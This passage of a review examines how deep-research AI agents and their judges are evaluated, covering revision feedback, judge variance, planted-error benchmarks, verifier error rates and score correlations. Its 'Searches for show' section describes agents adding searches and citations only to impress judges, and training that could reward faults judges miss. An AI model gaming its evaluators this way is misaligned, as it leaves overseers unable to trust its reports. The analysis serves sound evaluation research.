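In the second round, GPT-4.1 met 219 further criteria but lost 281 it had met before, and its average score fell by 5 points. The framework writes each report from scratch, so anything the agent found earlier can disappear. GPT-4.1 kept only 27 percent of the web addresses it had cited before and lost 23.6 percent of the criteria it had met. DeepSeek kept 54 percent of its addresses and lost 9.0 percent of its criteria. Sabharwal and colleagues conclude that agents need a way to preserve good material during a revision. According to their summary of an earlier study, *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026), agents also tended to lose good content when asked for specific additions.

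A revision can make a report worse, as happened in a task about the finances of CME Group, which runs financial exchanges. After receiving feedback to use the company's quarterly filings, the agent found some of the missing figures but reported that one quarter's cash flow was unavailable, so the calculations that depended on it failed. It also replaced a correct figure for net income with a wrong one and dropped a $500 million debt from its list. The score fell from 14.0 to 10.1.

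For GPT-4.1, the second round mainly helped weak reports. Reports that improved had averaged 44.7 before the revision, while those that got worse had averaged 66.2. Sabharwal and colleagues attribute this to weaker reports having more room to improve. Chance probably contributes too, since a report with an unluckily low score is likely to score higher next time even without useful advice.

The name "process-level feedback" is also somewhat misleading, because the model infers its advice about the research process from the grades of the finished report, without using the trace. The feedback is based on the same criteria that determine the final score. Ordinary users have no such expert rubric, so their own comments may produce smaller gains than the 8 to 15 points seen here.

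The study therefore doesn't test whether an agent benefits from learning where its first error occurred. Sabharwal and colleagues cite earlier research that gives some reason to think it would, because language models had more trouble finding their mistakes than correcting them. An agent that was reliably told where the error occurred could also revise only what depends on it and keep the rest of the report. In the Odense run, it would correct the date, repeat the third search and rewrite the conclusion. But an auditor that misses the first error three times out of four would often send the agent back to the wrong step.

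### Whether searching or writing is at fault

A diagnosis can also help developers improve the agent itself. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* traced 84.7 percent of the citation errors in the final reports of AI-Q, a multi-agent system, to the orchestrator, which coordinates the other agents. Yet the orchestrator had one of the lowest error rates of any agent in the system. Both can be true if most of the final text passes through the orchestrator. Adding one sentence to a prompt raised citation recall (how fully citations support the report's statements) by 5 percent and citation precision (how many of the citations are relevant) by 3 to 7 percent, without making the reports worse.

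In AI-Q, most errors in the finished report did not come from the agents that did the searching. But in another system in the study, which used a smaller model, the agents invented content at every stage.

CLAIMWRITER tests the role of writing more directly by replacing only the agent's report writer. In three systems, the replacement cut hallucination by 62 to 78 percent (a factor of 2.6 to 4.5), according to its developers' own audit. If the figures are right, a different writer could prevent most of these systems' hallucinations without any change to the search. The figures need independent confirmation, and a writer can also reduce hallucination by making fewer or vaguer claims. Still, an experiment that changes one component is better evidence about the cause than a judge's opinion of a trace.

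The error rates from Wang and colleagues seem to agree, since retrieval spans rarely contained errors and decisions often did. But this difference depends partly on their rules, which don't count a failed search as an error unless the agent relies on what it failed to find. If an agent never found the council's page and assumed that the subsidy began in 2021, the experts would mark the assumption, although a better search would have prevented it.

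Searching matters more when the answer is hard to find. Yu and colleagues found ineffective queries in 47 of MiroThinker-30B's 100 runs on BrowseComp. On another test, with GPT-5 mini as the model, the agent stopped too early in 75 of 100 runs, which was the most common problem. Better writing could not have supplied the missing facts. The gains from feedback also suggest that the research was lacking, because the revised reports covered subjects that the agents had not researched properly the first time.

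The two stages can also fail together. Zhan and colleagues had a language model look for the earliest decisive error in runs on short-answer questions. For most agents, this was often a claim invented in an interim summary, written after a search but before the final answer. When the search had failed, some of the commercial agents also invented an answer at the end of a run with no earlier detectable errors, while Salesforce's agent tended to report that it had found nothing.

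Unsupported statements therefore come mostly from how agents summarise and write, while missing content comes more often from what they search for. The evidence for the first point is stronger, because CLAIMWRITER changes the writer but keeps the search the same. An experiment on the second point would keep the same writer and give it pages found by a better searcher. If the reports became more complete but contained as many unsupported claims as before, developers would have good reason to work on the two problems separately.

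## How far process scores can be trusted

Even DRIFT, which only looks for faulty steps, usually misses the first faulty step. A judge that scores a whole run for depth or critical thinking has a vaguer task, and there are no reference scores to check its scores against. Evaluators can still measure how much a score depends on the choice of judge and test whether the judge detects errors they have planted.

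### Changing the judge

*MiroEval* normally uses GPT-5.2 to score the research process. To see how much this choice matters, the team had Gemini 2.5 Pro grade six of the 13 systems again on the 70 tasks without attachments. These are the process scores:

| System | GPT judge | Gemini judge | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiroThinker-H1 | 74.7 | 91.3 | 16.6 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 73.1 | 90.2 | 17.1 |
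| MiroThinker-1.7 | 72.7 | 91.0 | 18.3 |
| MiroThinker-1.7-mini | 68.5 | 89.8 | 21.3 |
| Gemini Deep Research | 67.1 | 87.9 | 20.8 |
| ChatGLM Agent | 65.6 | 85.7 | 20.1 |

The six systems ranked in the same order under both judges for overall score, synthesis and factuality. Only the process ranking changed. OpenAI's product and MiroThinker-1.7 swapped places, but this is minor because less than a point separates them under either judge. The narrower spread of Gemini's scores matters more. OpenAI's lead over MiroThinker-1.7-mini shrinks from 4.6 points to 0.4, so a buyer who saw only Gemini's scores could hardly tell the two apart.

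The increase is also nearly as large as the 21.6-point gap between the best and worst of all 13 systems under the GPT judge. A process score therefore means little unless the judge is named, and scores from different judges shouldn't be listed in the same table.

Gemini raised the scores of ChatGLM and MiroThinker-1.7-mini by about as much as that of Google's own agent, and raised the score of OpenAI's agent by less. A simpler explanation than favouritism is that Gemini gives generally high scores and that lower scores have more room to rise.

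A judge gives fairly steady scores when it grades the same work again. On the 30 tasks with attachments, the team had the GPT judge grade four systems three times each. OpenAI's process scores were 66.8, 65.0 and 66.2, while MiroThinker-H1's varied by only 0.3 points. Rewording the judge's prompt changed process scores by at most 1.8 points. Differences of one or two points between systems are therefore too small to rely on. Scores may vary even more than these tests show, because the team repeated only the grading, and an agent that researches the same question again may do better or worse.

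### What the human ranking confirms

*MiroEval* also compared its scores with human judgement. Five volunteers looked at five tasks and ranked the ten systems that can handle attachments. Their top three were the same as the benchmark's, and the paper reports a Kendall's τ of 0.91 between the two rankings. The ranks printed in the paper give 0.87, because three of the 45 pairs of systems are in a different order. Either value means close agreement, although five tasks are a small sample.

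The volunteers saw each system's report together with the record of its research, and gave one ranking for overall quality. They may have relied mostly on the reports, which are easier to read than the records. In a rough check using the published scores, ranking the systems by synthesis and factuality alone agrees with the volunteers at 0.91, and ranking them by process alone agrees at 0.82. The difference amounts to two pairs of systems, so it doesn't show that the process score is worse. But the benchmark would have matched the volunteers at least as well without any process score, so the match isn't evidence for that score. To test the process score, people would have to read the records without the reports and rate something specific, such as depth.

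### Runs with planted errors

Evaluators can avoid the question of what people would prefer by adding an error to a run themselves and checking whether the judge detects it. Wang, He and colleagues (2026) built the REFLECT benchmark this way in *Time to REFLECT*. They took runs and reports from research agents and chose a type of error that one step or passage did not contain. A language model then rewrote only that part to introduce the error. In the Odense run, for example, it might change a correct note about the subsidy into a misreading. Two annotators checked that the altered version contained the intended error and no other major one.

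The benchmark has 140 pairs with an error in the agent's reasoning, 132 with an error in its use of tools and 200 with an error in the report. The judge scores the two versions separately and passes if it gives the original a higher score. These are the pass rates of six of the 14 judges, in percent:

| Judge | Reasoning | Tool use | Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 26.4 | 54.5 | 47.5 |
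| GPT-OSS-120B | 45.7 | 27.3 | 46.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 37.1 | 50.8 | 38.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.3 | 53.0 | 35.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.1 | 28.0 | 32.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0 | 1.5 | 39.5 |

The highest score in each of the three columns is also the highest among all 14 judges. Two of these scores are below 50 percent and the third is only slightly above it, but comparing them with a coin toss is misleading because a tie counts as a failure. A judge that gives both versions 7 out of 10 fails, and a single altered step in a long run may not seem worth a whole point. Qwen3-32B must have given many ties, since even random scores would sometimes have favoured the original. The results therefore show that judges often do not lower a score for a single error, not that they prefer faulty research.

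The judges also miss different kinds of errors. GPT-5.4 detected 90.9 percent of structural errors in tool use, but this category seems to contain only 11 pairs. It detected 37.0 percent of tool-use errors that concerned grounding in evidence, which matter more for traceability.

Evaluators can often get better results by having the judge score individual steps or passages. When judges marked several qualities separately, scoring steps instead of whole runs raised GPT-5.4's pass rate for reasoning errors from 37.1 to 55.7 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 24.1 to 55.4 percent. But some errors, such as shallow reflection on the evidence, are easier to see in a whole run. In a real run, the evaluator also doesn't know which step contains the error, so the judge has to score every step, and each additional step could produce a false alarm. REFLECT doesn't measure false alarms, because every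 pair contains an error.

Asking for separate marks also has mixed effects. For reports, it helped all four judges in this comparison. For whole runs, it raised GPT-5.4's pass rate from 22.9 to 37.1 percent but slightly lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's, from 25.0 to 24.1 percent. *Time to REFLECT* suggests that weaker judges struggle to read a long run and apply several criteria at once. *MiroEval* asks its judge for eight marks per run, but first converts the raw log into a shorter, structured form, which may make judging easier.

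A judge that misses half of all errors can still rank agents correctly if it misses the same share for each. But detection rates depend on the kind of error. Suppose one agent makes 10 tool-use errors and another makes 20 reasoning errors. At the detection rates for Claude Opus 4.7, the judge would notice about five of the first agent's errors and four of the second's, so the second agent would look slightly better despite making twice as many errors.

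Planted errors are limited as a test because a language model wrote them and they don't affect the rest of the run. When an agent actually misreads a date, it goes on to search for the wrong years. Those searches give a judge more chances to notice the error, but they can also make the run look more consistent and the error harder to see.

The same method can test graders of finished reports. In *DREAM*, Ben Avraham, Li and colleagues (2026) chose 20 questions whose answers change quickly, such as the legal status of TikTok in the United States. For each question, they produced a current report in December 2025 and two others written as if the agent's knowledge had ended in January 2025 or January 2024. An existing benchmark gave the current reports 50.02 for comprehensiveness and those with the January 2025 cutoff 50.04.

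Ben Avraham and colleagues argue that a grader needs tools similar to the researcher's, because a model without web access can't detect that a report is out of date. They were testing graders of reports, but the argument also applies to graders of traces. A judge that reads only the trace can confirm that the agent opened the city council's page, but can't detect that the council has since published a newer one or that one more search would have found a better source.

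### What a verifier's mistakes do to a rate

Fabrication rates come from a verifier, a program that decides whether the evidence supports a claim. Verifiers sometimes wrongly reject or accept claims. *MiroEval* gives two examples from its fact-checking agent. The agent rejected the statement that the video game Star Raiders came out in 1979, because Wikipedia gives 1980 as its publication year, although the game was already on sale with Atari's computers in 1979. It accepted the statement that a company's revenue from generative AI products had grown by over 200 percent, although the source gives nearly 400 percent.

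Zhan and colleagues report that the DeepHalluBench verifier correctly judged 95.2 percent of the claims in FEVER but 87.3 percent of those in SciFact-Open, a set of claims about scientific papers. The FEVER result probably overstates the verifier's accuracy, because the researchers chose their similarity threshold on that dataset. The small inference model that settles the easier claims was also trained on FEVER. When this model was more than 99 percent confident, it was right 98.5 percent of the time on a sample from FEVER but 90.1 percent of the time on one from SciFact-Open.

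An error rate of 5 or 13 percent may sound acceptable, but most claims in a report are sound, so even a small share of false alarms adds up. Suppose that 5 percent of an agent's claims are fabricated, that the verifier catches 90 percent of fabrications, and that it wrongly flags 10 percent of sound claims. These inputs are illustrative and don't come from DeepHalluBench. Out of 1,000 claims, the verifier flags

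- 45 of the 50 fabricated claims
- 95 of the 950 sound claims

The measured fabrication rate is 140/1,000, or 14 percent, almost three times the true rate. Two thirds of the flagged claims are sound. In general, with π for the true rate, s for the share of fabrications that the verifier catches and f for the share of sound claims that it flags, the measured rate is

m = πs + (1 − π)f

An evaluator who knows s and f can recover the true rate from π = (m − f)/(s − f). With the values above, this gives the correct rate, (0.14 − 0.10)/(0.90 − 0.10) = 0.05. If the verifier is instead lenient, catching only 70 percent of fabrications and flagging 2 percent of sound claims, the same measured rate of 14 percent corresponds to a true rate of about 18 percent. An evaluator who doesn't know what kind of mistakes the verifier makes therefore can't tell whether the measured rate is too high or too low.

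The fabrication rates in DeepHalluBench range from 9.8 to 15.1 percent, similar to the verifier's 12.7 percent error rate on SciFact-Open. This doesn't mean that all the measured fabrications are verifier errors, because the 12.7 percent includes missed errors as well as false alarms, and on real runs a claim has to fail two rounds of checks before it counts as fabricated. The verifier also accepts ambiguous claims, which makes false alarms less likely. Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that they can't directly measure how much supporting evidence their verifier finds in real runs, because nobody has labelled the evidence in those runs.

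Comparisons between agents are somewhat more reliable than the rates themselves. If s and f are the same for all agents, their order doesn't change, but the differences shrink. With the illustrative values, true rates of 2 and 8 percent become measured rates of 11.6 and 16.4 percent, so a fourfold difference looks modest. But if one agent's reports are more technical than another's, f may differ between them, and their order could change too.

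The choice of tasks adds to the uncertainty, because Zhan and colleagues used their own evaluator's error scores to select 75 of the 100 tasks in DeepHalluBench. This favours tasks on which agents make many mistakes, but also tasks on which the evaluator raises many false alarms. The selection kept 75 percent of the candidate tasks on geography and the environment, a larger share than in any other field. Zhan and colleagues attribute this to agents' difficulty with specialised subjects, but the evaluator may have trouble with the same subjects.

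Evaluators could separate the two effects by having experts read the sources for a random sample of claims from the final runs, including claims the verifier accepted. This would give values of s and f for the claims the verifier judges in those runs. The sample of accepted claims would have to be fairly large, because fabrications are rare among them.

### Thirteen systems and one correlation

The best argument that process scores measure something useful is that they predict report quality. In *MiroEval*'s published tables, the process score has a correlation of 0.86 with the average of the synthesis and factuality scores, slightly below the 0.88 that the paper reports. Most of this correlation comes from factuality, which correlates with process at 0.85, compared with 0.66 for synthesis.

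The process score depends partly on the report, because half of it measures how well the report matches the research. The table gives correlations with report quality for the whole process score and for the ratings of the research alone, calculated from the published tables:

| Systems included | Number | Whole process score | Ratings of the research alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All systems | 13 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
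| Without the three MiroThinker versions | 10 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Without MiroThinker and OpenAI | 9 | 0.61 | 0.72 |

MiroThinker's three versions and OpenAI's product are the top four on both process and report quality, and they account for much of the high correlation. Without them, the correlation for the whole score falls to 0.61. With only nine systems left, the approximate 95 percent confidence interval runs from −0.09 to 0.91, so the relationship could be almost absent or very strong. Some of the fall is expected, because the remaining reports are more similar in quality. The correlation for the ratings of the research alone falls less, which gives some support to the process score.

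The confidence interval also assumes that the systems are independent. Three of the 13 are versions of one company's agent, so the 13 together provide less information than 13 unrelated products would.

Even a correlation of 0.86 allows large exceptions. Kimi and Manus have the same process score, 64.2, but the average of synthesis and factuality is 70.6 for Kimi and 64.0 for Manus. A new product's process score would give a rough idea of where it ranks, but wouldn't replace grading its reports.

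The correlation also doesn't show that better research causes better reports. A more capable language model probably plans better searches and writes better prose, so both scores would rise together even if the searches made no difference to the report. Models from the GPT family graded both the process and the reports, and a bias toward a particular style could raise both scores. A product that displays a fuller record of its work may also get a higher process score, and the companies that build such products may also make agents that are better in other respects.

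An experiment could test whether better research leads to better reports by changing the research and keeping everything else the same. For example, a developer could run one agent with and without follow-up searches, use the same language model to write the reports, and have judges compare them without seeing the traces. An easier test would use existing data to check whether an agent writes its best reports on the tasks where it does its best research. This comparison removes differences between companies and models, but harder tasks could still lower both the process and report scores.

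### Searches for show

A score may stop describing research well once developers train agents to raise it. Suppose an agent has already decided, from memory, that the subsidy caused the rise in bicycle sales. It then runs two more searches, opens a page from each, and writes in its notes that both confirm the conclusion. The agent would have reached the same conclusion whatever the pages contained, but the trace now includes verification and more sources, and the judge can link the conclusion to recorded evidence.

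The weights in *MiroEval* show how much this could be worth. Each of the five ratings of the research makes up a tenth of the process score, and each alignment score makes up a sixth. Suppose that the extra searches raise four of the five ratings by 10 points, lower efficiency by 10, and raise the score for how well the trace supports the report by 20. The process score then increases by

(4 × 10 − 10)/10 + 20/6 = 3 + 3.3 = 6.3 points

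These increases are invented, but the result is slightly more than the 6.0-point gap between OpenAI's agent and Google's. The report would contain the same conclusion, with two more citations. Only the efficiency rating counts against the extra searches, and it and the other four ratings have the least influence on the score.

In best-of-N, a common method that developers already use, an agent researches the same question several times and a judge picks the best attempt. *Time to REFLECT* tested this by having judges pick the original from a group that also contained four to seven damaged versions. They succeeded less often than when comparing the original with a single damaged version, and the drop was larger for research processes than for reports. Part of the drop occurs because a larger group contains more wrong choices. But the result also shows that selection with an imperfect judge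 favours runs whose faults the judge can't detect. Training repeats this kind of selection many times, so the agent can learn to produce those faults.

*Time to REFLECT* also cites earlier projects that use judges or reward models to train how agents search, reason and cite sources. Neither it nor *MiroEval* used its own scores to train an agent, so neither measures how often agents learn to add searches or citations for show. Khan and Bhuyan's results can't establish what a reward for citations would do either, because their search agents learned from rewards for correct answers.

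For a direct test, evaluators would train two copies of the same model, one with a reward for supported citations and one without. They would then measure how many of each copy's citations pass a check against the source, and how many of its claims change when the source changes, as in *Cited but Unused*. If the reward raises only the number of citations that pass, the agent has learned to find pages that agree with what it was going to write anyway. If both numbers rise, the reward has made the agent rely more on its sources.

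Evaluators can make gaming harder by keeping one judge out of training and using it only for the final test. They can also remove a page from the agent's library and repeat the run. If the conclusion stays the same, the agent may not have relied on that page, although a careful agent with three good sources will also reach the same conclusion from the other two. The agent's stated reasons are less useful as evidence because the agent writes them and training can shape them too.

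### Cost and age

Checking process scores by hand is slow. In the audit by Zhan and colleagues, an annotator needed 10 to 20 seconds for each claim or action, and a run had about 440 of them. If all 600 runs in DeepHalluBench were as long, one person would need roughly 730 to 1,470 hours, or 18 to 37 working weeks, to check everything once. A careful check could take far longer, because 10 to 20 seconds is very little time to compare a claim with a source, and the specialists in *DeepFact* often misjudged claims without assistance.

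Automatic grading costs less, but the cost depends on what it covers. For the 70 tasks without attachments, the fact-checking agent in *MiroEval* had to find evidence on about 57,000 statements, while the process judge had only 910 runs to score, one for each system and task. Rating a trace broadly can therefore cost less than checking the facts in a report, but checking every claim in the trace is likely to cost more. *Time to REFLECT* found that more expensive ways of judging were usually more accurate, but that spending more improved accuracy less for research processes than for reports because the traces are so long. A developer could save money by rating every run broadly and checking individual claims only in a random sample.

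The measurements also go out of date quickly. Companies have already replaced the systems that *MiroEval* tested in March 2026. Its Claude agent ran on Opus 4.6, and by May *Time to REFLECT* was using Claude Opus 4.7 as a judge. The published scores are a poor guide to which product to buy now. Findings that hold across many systems, such as the gap between what reports conclude and what traces support, may last longer, but confirming this requires new measurements. The judges have changed too, and newer ones may detect more of the planted errors.

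*MiroEval* can generate new tasks at any time. But if the tasks, the agents and the judge all change between two editions of the benchmark, nobody can tell which of them caused a change in the scores. Evaluators who want to measure progress should store the old traces and reports, so that a new judge can grade them alongside the new ones.
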